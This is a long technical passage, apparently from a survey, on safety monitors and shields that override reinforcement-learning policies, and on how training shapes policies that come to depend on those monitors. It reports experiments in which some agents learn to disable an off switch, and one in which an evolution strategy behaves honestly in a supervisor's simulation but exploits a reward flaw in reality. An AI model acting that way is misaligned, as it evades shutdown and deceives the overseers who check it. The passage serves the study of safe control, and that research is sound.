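A designer can also choose an override that the policy doesn't need to be told about. Römer and colleagues built a filter that slows or stops the arm along its planned path but never pushes it off. They gave the policy camera images and joint angles but no speeds, so that slowing down would not by itself make the policy's inputs unfamiliar. When the robot sorted blocks next to a person's moving hand, it succeeded in 80% of trials with this filter and 43% with a control barrier function filter that pushed the arm aside. With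 no filter, it succeeded in 77% but broke the safety rules in every trial.

If the action is described by a path and a speed along it, this is a partial override in which the monitor sets the speed and the policy still controls the path. The remaining actions in a chunk are still usable because the arm goes through the same positions in the same order, only later. This works well when the obstacle is a hand that will soon move out of the way. If a box blocks the path, the arm stops in front of it and stays there until the policy proposes another route.

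## What training teaches a policy whose action is partly replaced

On SafeLIBERO, Hu and colleagues added a monitor to VLAs that had already finished training. If the monitor is active during training, its overrides change the rewards the policy receives and therefore what it learns. The policy might learn to brake before the monitor has to, or it might keep proposing the same rejected action indefinitely. The outcome depends on the learning algorithm and on whether the training data record the proposed action or the executed one.

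### Safe interruptibility

Research on this question goes back to *Safely Interruptible Agents* by Orseau and Armstrong (2016). Their example is a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for the more important job of carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone shuts the robot down and carries it indoors, so the trip earns nothing. This lowers the average reward for going outside to at most 0.5, so the robot learns to stay in and sort, even though its owners only meant to keep it dry.

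Orseau and Armstrong call a learning agent safely interruptible if it ends up acting as though nobody would ever interrupt it again. In their framework, an interruption temporarily replaces the agent's policy with one that might, for example, stop a robot or back it away from a cliff. The interruption replaces the whole action, and its trigger depends on the situation, not on what the agent was about to do.

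"Safely Interruptible Agents" (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) proves that the common learning algorithm Q-learning is safely interruptible. Another algorithm, Sarsa, isn't, but a small change makes it so. The proofs require interruptions to be random at first and to become certain only gradually, because a robot that is always stopped at the same door never learns what is behind it.

### The Modified-Action MDP

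Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended the idea to almost any change that a monitor could make to an action. They started from the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of reinforcement learning, which consists of states, actions, rewards, a discount factor and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. Their Modified-Action MDP has one more component:

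P_A(u | π, s),

the probability that the machine executes action u in state s when its policy is π. In an ordinary MDP this is simply the probability that the policy assigns to u. With a monitor, there are two policies to keep apart. The proposed policy is π itself, and the executed policy is what an observer would infer from watching the machine. Langlois and Everitt call them the virtual and the empirical policy.

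P_A can depend on the entire policy, not just the action it proposes, so the model covers a supervisor who examines the network before letting it act as well as a robot with a damaged motor. A partial override is one of the simpler cases it covers.

### Why some algorithms ignore the monitor

Q-learning keeps a table of values Q(s, a), each of which estimates the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. (This Q measures reward, unlike the safety margin that Oh and colleagues estimated for their racing filter.) After each step, the algorithm moves the entry for the executed action u towards

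r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state and the maximum is over all actions a′.

Nothing in this formula depends on the monitor. The reward and the next state depend on u, regardless of how it was chosen. The maximum is the value of carrying out the best action in the next state, even if the monitor would block that action. So the table converges to the values that actions would have without a monitor, and the policy proposes whatever would be best without one. Langlois and Everitt prove this, provided that training executes every action in every state infinitely often.

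Direct reward maximisation has the opposite result. An evolution strategy, for example, generates many variants of a policy, runs them and favours those with the highest total reward, regardless of how they earn it. A variant therefore scores badly if it triggers overrides that reduce its reward. The surviving policy adapts to the monitor in any way that increases reward, which can mean proposing actions that the monitor accepts or avoiding states where it intervenes.

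Empirical Sarsa, as Langlois and Everitt call it, accounts for future overrides but ignores the present one. It replaces the maximum in Q-learning's update with the value of the next action that the machine actually executes, so overrides at later steps reduce the values of the actions that lead to them. But the policy still picks the action with the highest value now, as if the machine were certain to execute it. In some environments, Empirical Sarsa has no stable solution. Virtual Sarsa instead uses the next action from the proposed policy. It ignores overrides altogether, as Q-learning does, and is essentially the fix that Orseau and Armstrong had suggested.

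Virtual Sarsa ignores the monitor even though it is on-policy, meaning that it learns only from the current policy's own behaviour. It is a counterexample to earlier researchers' view that only off-policy algorithms, which can learn from any behaviour, ignore the monitor. That view fitted the results at the time, because Q-learning ignores the monitor and is off-policy, while Sarsa takes the monitor into account and is on-policy.

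### Simulation-Oversight and Off-Switch

Langlois and Everitt tested the four algorithms in small artificial environments. In Simulation-Oversight, an agent chooses whether to do a task in reality or in a simulation, and gets its choice 90% of the time. It can complete the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Honest work earns a reward of 2 in reality and 0 in the simulation, and exploiting the flaw earns 1 more in either place. Whenever the agent is in reality, a supervisor first runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task, with a penalty of 3.

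In Off-Switch, the agent crosses a grid to reach a goal. On the way, it has a 50% chance of being permanently interrupted, unless it first detours to press a button that disables the off switch. The average rewards in the table follow from the rules of Simulation-Oversight.

| Algorithm | Where it chooses to work | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward | Disables the off switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
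| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Exploits | −2.6 | No |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Exploits | −2.6 | No |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Exploits | 0.6 | Yes |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Works honestly | Exploits | 2.7 | Yes |

In Simulation-Oversight, each algorithm's policy was the same in all 100 training runs. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa cheated openly and lost almost every time. Empirical Sarsa went to the simulation, where nobody checks. The evolution strategy needed far more training data but found a policy that behaves well in the test and cheats afterwards. An honest policy would have averaged 1.8.

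Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably preferable here despite their low reward, because the supervisor can see from their failures that the reward is flawed. Both algorithms also leave the off switch alone. Their disadvantage appears in a third environment, Whisky-Gold, where an agent can pick up a small reward by drinking whisky, which makes 90% of its later actions random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drink it because they ignore changes to their actions, even harmful ones they cause themselves.

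### Rewards for the overtaking car

When the monitor replaces the policy's whole action, designers have a reason to prefer algorithms that ignore the monitor. The overtaking car shows that partial overrides complicate this. The calculation below is derived from Langlois and Everitt's results, not from an experiment.

Suppose accelerating and pulling out earns 10, braking and staying in lane earns 6, accelerating and staying in lane earns 0, and braking and pulling out earns −5. In a random 90% of cases, the monitor changes "accelerate" to "brake" and leaves the steering alone. The table compares this with a monitor that just as often replaces the whole action with braking and staying in lane.

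| Proposal | No monitor | Monitor replaces the acceleration | Monitor replaces both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate and pull out | 10 | −3.5 | 6.4 |
| Brake and stay | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Accelerate and stay | 0 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Brake and pull out | −5 | −5 | 4.9 |

A policy that ignores the monitor proposes to accelerate and pull out. This is still the best proposal if the monitor replaces the whole action. But if the monitor replaces only the acceleration, then 90% of the time the car pulls out and brakes in front of faster traffic. That earns −5, compared with 10 when the monitor doesn't intervene, so the policy averages 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−5) = −3.5. A policy that accounts for the monitor proposes to brake and stay in lane, which earns 6.

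The general reason is simple. If the monitor intervenes with probability p, whatever the policy proposes, then the expected reward of proposal a under a whole override is

(1 − p) r(a) + p r(b).

The second term is the same for every proposal, so the best proposal is the same as it would be without a monitor. Under a partial override, b becomes a combined action that includes the values kept from the policy's proposal, so the second term depends on the proposal and the best proposal can change. For the overtaking car, it changes once p exceeds 4/15, or about 27%.

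Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa would settle on −3.5 here, because all three choose the current action as if the car were certain to execute it. An evolution strategy would find 6.

Ignoring a whole override is harmless only if the trigger does not depend on the proposal and the task has a single step. If the monitor made an emergency stop worth 2 for 90% of proposals to accelerate, proposing to accelerate and pull out would earn 2.8, less than braking in lane. Over several steps, an agent that ignores interruptions can enter states where they are frequent. In a two-state example from Orseau and Armstrong, such an agent gets a return of at most 1.75 instead of 1.8.

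Q-learning, the algorithm that leaves the off switch alone, can still avoid the mismatch if the monitor announces that it will brake and the policy then chooses its steering again. Q-learning's table contains the correct values for braking and staying in lane (6) and for braking and pulling out (−5), so the policy chooses to stay in lane. The car then accelerates and pulls out in 10% of cases and brakes in lane in the rest, which averages 6.4. Letting the policy choose again requires no change to how the table learns.

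### When the monitor never lets an action through

The Q-learning theorem holds only if the car tries every action. If the monitor replaced every acceleration with braking, the car would never accelerate, and the table's entries for accelerating would keep their initial values.

The outcome would then depend on the initial values. If the entry for accelerating and pulling out started at 0, the policy would soon learn that braking and staying earns 6, and would propose that. If it started at 20, the policy would propose accelerating and pulling out forever, because the algorithm would attribute the −5 from each attempt to braking and pulling out, the action the car had executed.

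Langlois and Everitt point out that a policy that sometimes tries random actions is not guaranteed to explore a Modified-Action MDP, because the monitor decides which of those actions the machine carries out. Orseau and Armstrong's gradual increase in interruptions is one remedy, but few designers would let a real car execute unsafe actions just to train the policy. They would have to gather that experience in a simulator.

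### Which action to store

In all these examples, Q-learning stored the executed action. The designer can store the proposed one instead. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four kinds of training record, each of which also contains the state, the next state and a reward.

| Name | Action stored | Reward stored |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Proposed | As received |
| Adaption penalty | Proposed | Reduced when the monitor intervenes |
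| Safe action | Executed | As received |
| Both | Proposed in one record, executed in another | Reduced for the proposed action only |

When the stored action is the one the policy proposed, the algorithm treats the monitor as part of the environment. In the overtaking example, Q-learning would assign a value of −3.5 to proposing to accelerate and pull out, and the policy would switch to braking in lane. Langlois and Everitt note that the method works only if the override depends solely on the policy's output in the current state. This method can't represent a supervisor who runs the policy in a simulation before deciding whether to override.

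On-policy algorithms don't offer the same choice. Many of them raise or lower the probability of an action according to how well it turned out, by changing the network's weights in the direction

A ∇ log π(a | s),

where A measures how much better the outcome was than expected. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, state that such algorithms must store the proposed action, since they can learn only from actions that the current policy produced.

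In the overtaking example, the policy proposes to accelerate and pull out, the monitor makes the car brake instead of accelerating, and the car earns −5. If the record contains the executed action, the algorithm lowers the probability of braking and pulling out, which the policy hardly ever proposes. In the 10% of cases where the monitor doesn't intervene, the algorithm raises the probability of accelerating and pulling out. The policy therefore proposes this more and more often, even though it leads to −5 when the monitor intervenes.

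Off-policy algorithms can learn from either the executed action or the proposed one. If they use the executed action, the values are accurate for what the machine did, but the policy ignores the monitor. If they use the proposed action, the policy adapts to the monitor, which in Off-Switch would mean learning to disable the switch. A designer could store the executed action when a person uses the off switch and the proposed action when the monitor brakes. Langlois and Everitt suggest this principle when they observe that an algorithm can behave correctly in both Off-Switch and Whisky-Gold if the designer decides which interventions count as part of the environment.

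Krasowski and colleagues compared the records on a simulated quadrotor, averaging over two on-policy and three off-policy training set-ups. Storing the proposed action with a penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions, whether the monitor projected unsafe actions or replaced them with random safe ones. The two kinds of record that include the executed action helped with projection but did harm with replacement. Because the averages combine on-policy and off-policy algorithms, they can't show whether the executed action suits off-policy learning better, as the theory predicts.

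### Action aliasing

Policies with continuous actions usually learn from gradients. The algorithm estimates how a small change in the action would change the expected return and adjusts the network accordingly. An override can remove part of this information. Projection turns many unsafe proposals into one safe action, so they all lead to the same reward and next state. Markgraf and colleagues call this problem action aliasing.

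In the example of the obstacle jutting into the lane, the safe actions satisfy a₁ − 2a₂ ≥ 10. The projection turned the proposal (2, −1) into (3.2, −3.4), and it does the same to (3, −3) and (1, 1). The policy receives the same reward for all three, so it gets no sign that (3, −3) was almost safe while (1, 1) would have sped the car up.

The three proposals lie on a line in the direction (1, −2), at right angles to the boundary of the safe set. Changes in that direction have no effect on the executed action, whereas changes along the boundary have their full effect. A matrix J, called the Jacobian, expresses this by giving the change in the executed action for a small change in the proposal. For the projection it is

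J = I − wwᵀ/‖w‖², with rows (0.8, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.2).

Multiplying J by (1, −2) gives zero, so the gradient has no component in that direction. Steering and acceleration both still receive some signal, because that direction mixes the two.

When a partial override fixes one dimension of the action, the policy gets no gradient for that dimension. Suppose the monitor sets the acceleration to −8 m/s² whatever the policy proposes. Then J, the Jacobian of the executed action with respect to the proposed one, has rows (1, 0) for steering and (0, 0) for acceleration. The steering gradient passes through unchanged, and the acceleration gradient disappears. In general, J = I − M if the monitor's values don't depend on the proposal, where M is the diagonal matrix with 1s for the replaced dimensions and 0s elsewhere. If the monitor brakes harder when the policy steers towards the obstacle, the second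 row becomes (k, 0) for some number k, and the steering gradient also includes the effect of steering on braking.

The policy continues to learn the kept dimensions, and it learns to fit them to the monitor's values. In the example of the overtaking car, the training signal is much stronger for steering than for braking. While the policy proposes to accelerate, staying in lane earns 5.4 and pulling out earns −3.5. Once it stays in lane, proposing to brake earns 6 and proposing to accelerate earns 5.4. This gap is only 0.6 because the monitor overrides the policy in 90% of cases. It would be 6 without the monitor and zero if the monitor always intervened.

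While the monitor overrides the acceleration, the policy's own acceleration output can drift. Steering and acceleration usually come from the same network, so updates that improve the steering can also shift the acceleration, and the reward does not correct that shift. The policy may therefore perform badly if someone later removes the monitor.

Outright replacement also makes the executed action change abruptly at the safety boundary, which projection avoids. For the car 26 metres from a stationary obstacle, braking at 4.1 m/s² is acceptable, but a proposal to brake at 3.9 m/s² triggers full braking. A slightly firmer proposal would have given a much smoother stop, but the policy can't learn this from the gradient, which is zero for every unsafe proposal. A policy that varies its proposals at random can still discover the difference by occasionally crossing the boundary.

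### Monitor in the environment or in the policy

Designers can treat the monitor as part of the environment or as part of the policy. If it is part of the environment, the learning algorithm doesn't change. A second network, the critic, estimates the return for each proposed action and has to learn the effect of the overrides from data. If the monitor is part of the policy, it becomes the network's last layer. The algorithm differentiates through it, and the critic evaluates only safe actions.

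Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same in both cases. For some algorithms, training is also identical. For example, moving the monitor doesn't change any update in A2C, because A2C draws its actions at random and its critic evaluates states but not actions.

The two arrangements differ for algorithms such as TD3, whose policy outputs a single action and is trained by following the critic's gradient. With the monitor in the environment, action aliasing makes an accurate critic flat in the lost direction, but an imperfect critic often retains some slope there, which can be enough to move the policy. With the monitor in the policy, the Jacobian removes that direction from the gradient exactly, however accurate the critic is.

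The researchers trained TD3 on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor, steering around obstacles to a goal, and heating a building cheaply. Without any remedy for aliasing, putting the monitor in the environment worked clearly better than putting it in the policy on three of the tasks, and slightly worse on the pendulum. Several runs with the monitor in the policy never converged.

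Once remedies were added, the better of two versions that treated the monitor as part of the policy matched or beat, on every task, the version that treated it as part of the environment. But training took 3 to 12 times as long, because differentiating through the projection requires a lot of computation.

All of these experiments used projection. A monitor that overwrites the brake command takes much less computation to differentiate, since its Jacobian consists of ones and zeros. But for the same reason, putting it in the policy would give the algorithm no information about the acceleration, so the designer would still need a remedy.

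### Penalties and anticipation

The usual remedy is an intervention penalty. Instead of r, the policy receives

r − w‖a − u‖²,

where w sets the strength of the penalty. The three proposals that projection turned into (3.2, −3.4) now have different rewards. With w = 1, the penalty is 7.2 for (2, −1), 0.2 for (3, −3) and 24.2 for (1, 1), so the policy can tell that (3, −3) was nearly safe.

In a partial override, only the replaced dimensions contribute to the penalty. If the policy proposes an acceleration of −1 m/s² and the monitor executes −8, the penalty is the squared difference times a weight w, or 49w, however the policy steers. This penalty trains the policy to propose accelerations closer to the monitor's, which restores the learning signal that the override removed. The policy still learns to steer from the ordinary reward.

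The algorithm has to attach the penalty to the proposed action. If Q-learning stored the penalty with the executed action, it would penalise the car for braking, which is what the monitor made it do.

A penalty also changes which policy counts as best. In the version of the overtaking example where the monitor replaces the whole action, accelerating and pulling out is the best proposal, averaging 6.4. A fixed penalty of more than about 0.44 per intervention makes braking in lane rank higher, although it earns only 6. A penalty can also backfire if the policy finds an unwanted way to avoid interventions.

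The strength of the penalty therefore matters. In Markgraf and colleagues' experiments, penalties improved A2C considerably on the pendulum and the quadrotor, and slightly on heating. They made it slightly worse at steering around obstacles, where the best route passes close to the unsafe region. With TD3, a large penalty weight seriously harmed performance on the pendulum.

When the monitor is part of the policy, a reward penalty cannot restore the direction that the Jacobian removes. Designers can instead add the squared correction to the policy network's loss. This term pushes an unsafe proposal only to the edge of the safe set, because it penalises only the current step's correction. Markgraf and colleagues propose a second critic that estimates the total of future corrections. It can move the policy into the interior of the safe set, away from states where the monitor would soon intervene.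 The second critic did better than the simpler term on balancing and heating but worse on steering around obstacles.

Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, use a similar term that they call an anticipation loss:

E‖μ(s) − T(a)‖²,

where μ(s) is the policy's average action in state s, and T(a) is what the filter makes of the proposal a. For a projection, the gap between the two points in exactly the direction that aliasing removes. For a partial override, the gap in the replaced dimensions is the distance to the monitor's values. In the kept dimensions it consists only of the policy's own random variation, so the loss doesn't disturb them.

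Ju and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot with this loss and a learned filter that predicts falls up to half a second ahead. Each training record contained both the proposed and the executed action. When the researchers added noise or pushed the robot, it stayed upright more often than robots trained without a filter or with a different learned filter. Their main experiments test the whole method at once, so they don't show how much the anticipation loss contributed.

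Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues varied only the penalty. They trained a simulated drone to fly a figure of eight whose outer edges lay just beyond the permitted area, so the filter had to intervene. The maximum return was 250. The table shows the average return and how abruptly the drone's commands changed, both with the filter on.

| Training | Return | Abruptness of commands |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 16.4 |
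| Filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 9.4 |
| Filter, penalty weight 1 | 214.1 | 7.5 |
| Filter, penalty weight 10 | 210.7 | 3.8 |
| Filter, penalty weight 100 | 202.4 | 3.0 |

The returns varied by about 14 points either way, so the differences between the three lighter penalties mean little. The effect on the commands is much clearer, as the penalty reduces chattering by teaching the drone to stop proposing forbidden actions.

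On a real drone, training with the filter and a penalty weight of 1 raised the return from 263.5 to 316.1, out of a possible 375. A drone trained without the filter but penalized for breaking the limits reached 311.7, so most of the gain didn't depend on filtering during training. But it broke the limits in 14.3% of its training steps, compared with 6.3% for the drone trained with the filter.

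## Dependence on the monitor

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained a drone with a safety filter and the lightest intervention penalty. The drone scored 212.6 out of 250 with the filter on and 11.2 with it off. Its policy depended on the monitor, meaning it needed the monitor to behave safely or succeed at its task.

To test for dependence, an experimenter trains a policy, stops it from learning any further, and runs it with the monitor and without it. If J_on and J_off are the average results, the policy's dependence is

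D = J_on − J_off.

J can be the return, the share of successful runs or the share of runs without a safety violation, and these measures sometimes disagree.

A policy that fails both with and without the monitor lacks skill, and its D is close to zero because it has no success to lose. A large D doesn't prove that training with the monitor caused the dependence, since a policy trained without a monitor may also be unsafe on its own. The experimenter therefore needs to test a comparison group, trained without the monitor, in both conditions.

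Dependence also differs from gaming, in which a policy gains reward by passing the monitor's test in a way that defeats its purpose. Unlike dependence, which causes trouble when the monitor is off, gaming causes trouble while it is on.

### Docking a spacecraft

Hamilton and colleagues ran this test on 880 agents trained to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. For each combination of task, monitor, learning algorithm and training configuration, they trained ten agents with different random seeds, then ran each agent 100 times with the monitor and 100 times without it.

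Two of the five training configurations had no monitor, and one of these penalised the agent for breaking a safety limit. The other three had a monitor. One of them used no penalty, one penalised the agent when the monitor intervened, and one stored the executed action instead of the proposed one.

In the docking task, the spacecraft starts at rest 100 to 150 metres from its target and has to come within 20 metres at less than 0.2 m/s. The monitor enforces a speed limit that falls with the distance d in metres:

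v ≤ 0.2 + 0.00205d.

The limit is about 0.41 m/s at 100 metres and 0.24 m/s at 20 metres, so the policy still has to slow down slightly more by itself. The table shows the success rates of agents trained with PPO, an on-policy algorithm. Their monitor simulated a fallback controller and replaced the whole action if the fallback would otherwise fail.

| Task | Intervention penalty | Success with monitor | Success without monitor |
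|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| 2D docking | No | 92% | 34% |
| 2D docking | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| 3D docking | No | 50% | 44% |
| 3D docking | Yes | 89% | 92% |

The 2D agents trained without a penalty relied on the monitor to slow them down, and it intervened in about 137 steps per run. Without the monitor, the spacecraft broke the speed limits in 148 of 176 steps on average.

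The 3D agents trained with a penalty had learned to obey the limits. The monitor intervened in only one step across 1,000 runs, so removing it made no real difference. The same was true of the pendulum, where agents trained with a penalty never triggered the monitor.

The penalty worked less well in 2D, where the monitor still intervened in 108 steps per run. At 0.001 per step, the penalty totaled only about 0.11 per run, compared with a reward of 1 for docking. It may have been too small, but Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of its size to future work.

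Agents sometimes learned to depend on the monitor. The agents in each group trained identically except for the random seed, yet only some agents in the affected groups became dependent. Dependence was more common with PPO than with SAC, an off-policy algorithm, although the SAC agents hardly ever docked even with the monitor on.

Storing the executed action, which doesn't suit on-policy algorithms such as PPO, caused a particularly clear case of dependence on the monitor. PPO agents trained this way kept the pendulum up for all 200 steps with the monitor, but for an average of only 65 without it.

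### How much of the drop comes from training with a monitor?

The comparison group changes the interpretation of the 2D result. Agents that Hamilton and colleagues trained without a monitor or a penalty succeeded in 73% of runs when the monitor was added and in 27% without it. Agents trained with the monitor did no worse when it was removed, succeeding in 34% of runs.

Neither group's training reward included a penalty for speeding. Agents that trained without a monitor but with such a penalty succeeded in 93% of unassisted runs. Much of the drop from 92% to 34% may therefore have occurred because nothing in training taught the agents to slow down, and the monitor's interventions concealed this.

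The type of monitor also matters. The next table gives success rates for PPO agents in 2D docking, with the monitor on and then off. "Formula" means the monitor used a safe set worked out in advance, and "simulation" means it simulated the fallback at each step.

| Monitor | Trained without monitor or penalty | Trained with monitor, no penalty | Trained with monitor and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
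| Replacement, formula | 60% / 47% | 85% / 83% | 88% / 89% |
| Replacement, simulation | 73% / 27% | 92% / 34% | 73% / 46% |
| Projection, formula | 61% / 37% | 96% / 23% | 93% / 80% |
| Projection, simulation | 49% / 20% | 96% / 19% | 95% / 77% |

Replacement with a formula caused the least dependence. Hamilton and colleagues suggest that replacement lets the agent explore freely until the last moment, so it learns from more varied experience. Projection corrects the agent more gently but keeps it further from the limits. The researchers didn't test this explanation separately.

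Chance also has a large effect on scores. Agents that trained and ran without a monitor scored between 20% and 47% in four repeats of the same experiment. Comparing the same agents with the monitor on and off avoids some of this variation, and a drop from 96% to 23% is too large to dismiss as chance.

An agent can also succeed without the monitor but behave unsafely. The agents with 83% unassisted success broke the speed limits in about 155 of 230 steps, while those trained with the same monitor and a penalty broke them in about one step out of 703. Neither group depended on the monitor to dock, but only the second was nearly safe without it.

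### How strong the penalty has to be

In the drone experiment by Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, dependence varied greatly with the size of the penalty. The table shows each policy's average return with the filter on and off.

| Training | Filter on | Filter off |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
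| Filter, penalty weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, penalty weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

Dependence almost disappears somewhere between a penalty weight of 1 and 10. Action aliasing, in which the filter turns many different proposals into the same safe action, may explain this. When the penalty is light, the policy has little reason to prefer a proposal that would also work without the filter.

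At a weight of 10, however, the drone's results varied much more without the filter (standard deviation 50) than with it (14). The return also measures only how closely the drone follows its path. Every policy broke the safety limits with the filter off, although heavier penalties led to fewer violations. A policy that no longer needs the filter to perform its task can therefore still depend on it for safety.

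### Mistakes that a shielded agent never makes

A monitor that masks unsafe actions can cause dependence in another way, because the agent never experiences the consequences of those actions. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) studied this with a two-player version of the computer game Snake in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*. Each snake tries to eat all its apples first or cut the other snake off. Whenever the learning agent's snake approaches a crossing, the monitor, called a shield, calculates the risk of a collision along each path and blocks the riskier ones.

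They also tested "informed" shields, which gave the agent a reward of −100 for every blocked action. The strict version blocked any path with more than a 1% risk, and the lenient version allowed risks up to 50%. After training, each agent played 1,000 games with a strict shield and 1,000 without one.

| Training | Wins with shield | Wins without shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 913 | 870 |
| Ordinary shield | 906 | 698 |
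| Informed shield, strict | 919 | 776 |
| Informed shield, lenient | 925 | 741 |

All the agents did about equally well with the shield on, but the agent that had trained without a shield did clearly better than the others when it was off. That clear difference makes this stronger evidence of learned dependence than the 2D docking result with a simulated fallback.

The informed shields reduced dependence but didn't remove it. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the agent received the penalty too early. An unshielded agent loses reward for the move that causes a crash, while an informed shield penalises an earlier move that might lead to one. This may make the connection between the penalty and the crash harder to learn.

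### Fading out the shield

A designer can remove a shield gradually. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022), Carr, Junges and colleagues apply the shield with probability p at each step and lower p from 1 to 0 during training. At first the shield blocks every unsafe action. Later it lets a few through, and the agent learns from the resulting negative rewards while the shield still protects most of its actions.

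They tested this in six small grid worlds where the agent couldn't observe everything, for example because a moving robot was out of sight. Agents trained for 5,000 episodes, and in the two removal conditions the full shield was active for the first 1,000. The table shows the number of violations, averaged across the six tasks. An agent could commit at most one per episode.

| Shield | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
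|---|---|---|
| Never used | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Faded out | 27 | 5 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |

Even when the shield was removed suddenly, the agents were safer than those that had never had one, the opposite of the result in Snake. Rewards in Carr and colleagues' tasks were so rare that unshielded agents often learned very little, while shielded agents survived long enough to find the goal. Training with a shield can therefore make a policy better or worse once the shield is removed, depending on what the policy would have learned without it.

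Fading out a shield still causes some violations during training, and there were still five afterwards. Carr and colleagues recommend fading mainly where a shield is overcautious and a violation would be unfortunate but not dangerous. For a real car, this would have to be done in a simulator.

### The case for leaving the monitor on

Dependence does no harm if the monitor is always there. A driving policy also depends on the car's brakes, and nobody considers that a fault in the policy. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues take this view. They assume the filter will stay on and advise against removing it, even from policies trained with a penalty, because the safety guarantee would disappear.

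Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, give this position a mathematical basis. They consider a perfect filter φ, which turns a proposal a in state s into the executed action φ(s, a). If A(s) is the safe action set, a perfect filter satisfies two conditions:

φ(s, a) ∈ A(s) for every proposal a, and φ(s, a) = a for every a in A(s).

The filter corrects every unsafe proposal and leaves every safe one unchanged. By the theorem, the best return a policy can achieve with this filter equals the best return of any policy that is always safe.

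A policy that is always safe passes through the filter unchanged, so a policy that trains with the filter can achieve the same return. Everything a filtered policy executes is safe, so it can't achieve a higher return than the best safe policy. The maximum return with the filter therefore equals the maximum return of a safe policy.

The filtered environment is an ordinary Markov decision process, so an algorithm that is guaranteed to find the best policy in such processes will find it here without needing a penalty or any information about the filter. If training stops when the policy is within ε of the best filtered return, the executed behaviour is also within ε of the best safe return.

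The theorem requires a filter that is perfect for the largest possible safe set, and every training run must start in that set. The environment, the reward and the filter must not change over time, and the same filter must stay on after training. The theorem also describes only the limit of successful learning, so it doesn't guarantee that training will be fast or that a particular neural network will reach that limit.

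Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car with two tasks and five seeds. One filter checked that the car could still come to a stop, and training with it caused no violations. Another relied on a neural network's estimate of safety and allowed some violations, though fewer than either of the two methods without a filter. Policies trained with the filters matched or exceeded the returns of the unfiltered methods.

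The theorem allows a policy to depend completely on the monitor. When the car is 26 metres from a stationary obstacle, projection turns both full acceleration and gentle braking into braking at about 4 m/s². The two proposals therefore earn the same return, so a policy that always proposes full acceleration there can be optimal with the filter, even though the car would crash if the filter were removed.

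A monitor that controls only the brakes usually can't be a perfect filter, because the largest safe set includes states where only a swerve avoids a crash. The theorem's reasoning still applies if the monitor keeps the car inside a smaller, robustly invariant set, where braking is always enough. The policy can then achieve the best return available within that set, but it can't use any manoeuvre that leaves the set.

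### Learning to cooperate with a filter

Wu, Yang and colleagues, including Oh, also applied this approach to competitive games in *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026). They trained four-legged robots to reach the opponent's end of a small field first. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. They first trained a safety filter against an adversary that tried to make the robot fail. They then trained the playing policy with this filter on and kept the filter on in the tournament.

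The policy received no intervention penalty and no description of the filter. It learned only from what happened when the filter changed its actions, which Wu and colleagues describe as learning to "cooperate with the filter". In simulation it won 76.5% of its games, compared with 56.0% for the next-best method, and avoided safety violations in 90.0%.

The researchers also added the same filter to four other methods whose policies were trained without it. In this game, the share of games without a violation rose by up to 22.4 percentage points, but win rates changed by at most 7.4 points. In a second game, with one attacker and one defender, adding the filter lowered the win rates of three of the four methods by about 10 to 22 points. Wu and colleagues explain that these policies kept proposing unsafe actions, so the filter kept interrupting them.

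*FAITH* found a similar benefit in a simulated car. A policy that trained through the filter earned an average return of 19.20, compared with 8.96 for one that trained without it and had it added afterwards. When the researchers froze the finished filter and trained a new policy through it, that policy earned 18.46. The policy and the filter therefore don't need to learn together, as long as the policy trains with the filter it will later use.

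These experiments are good evidence for training with a filter that will stay on, but they don't show how much the policies depend on it. Wu and colleagues, for instance, don't report how their policy plays with the filter off, so "cooperation" could include relying heavily on the filter.

### Will the same monitor be there and working?

A monitor can fail, run late or change after a software update. Small changes may not matter. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues' filter accounted for corrections one step ahead in training and two steps ahead in evaluation, and the policies still flew well. After a larger change, such as a new monitor with different limits or a different fallback, the designer would have to test the policy again.

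Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge that their shield might not finish its calculation in time. Looking up to 17 steps ahead always took less than a second, but 20 steps could take about three seconds. They therefore recommend the shield only where the agent can wait for an answer, which a car on a motorway can't do.

Rare monitor errors matter more when a policy depends on the monitor. Suppose a monitor misses one unsafe proposal in 10,000, at random. The 2D docking agents trained without a penalty needed about 137 corrections per run, so about 1.4% of their runs would contain a missed correction. With the same monitor, agents that had learned from a speeding penalty needed about 0.6 corrections per run, so about 0.006% of their runs would contain one. A single missed correction might do no harm, but the monitor has over 200 times as many chances to miss one with the dependent policy.

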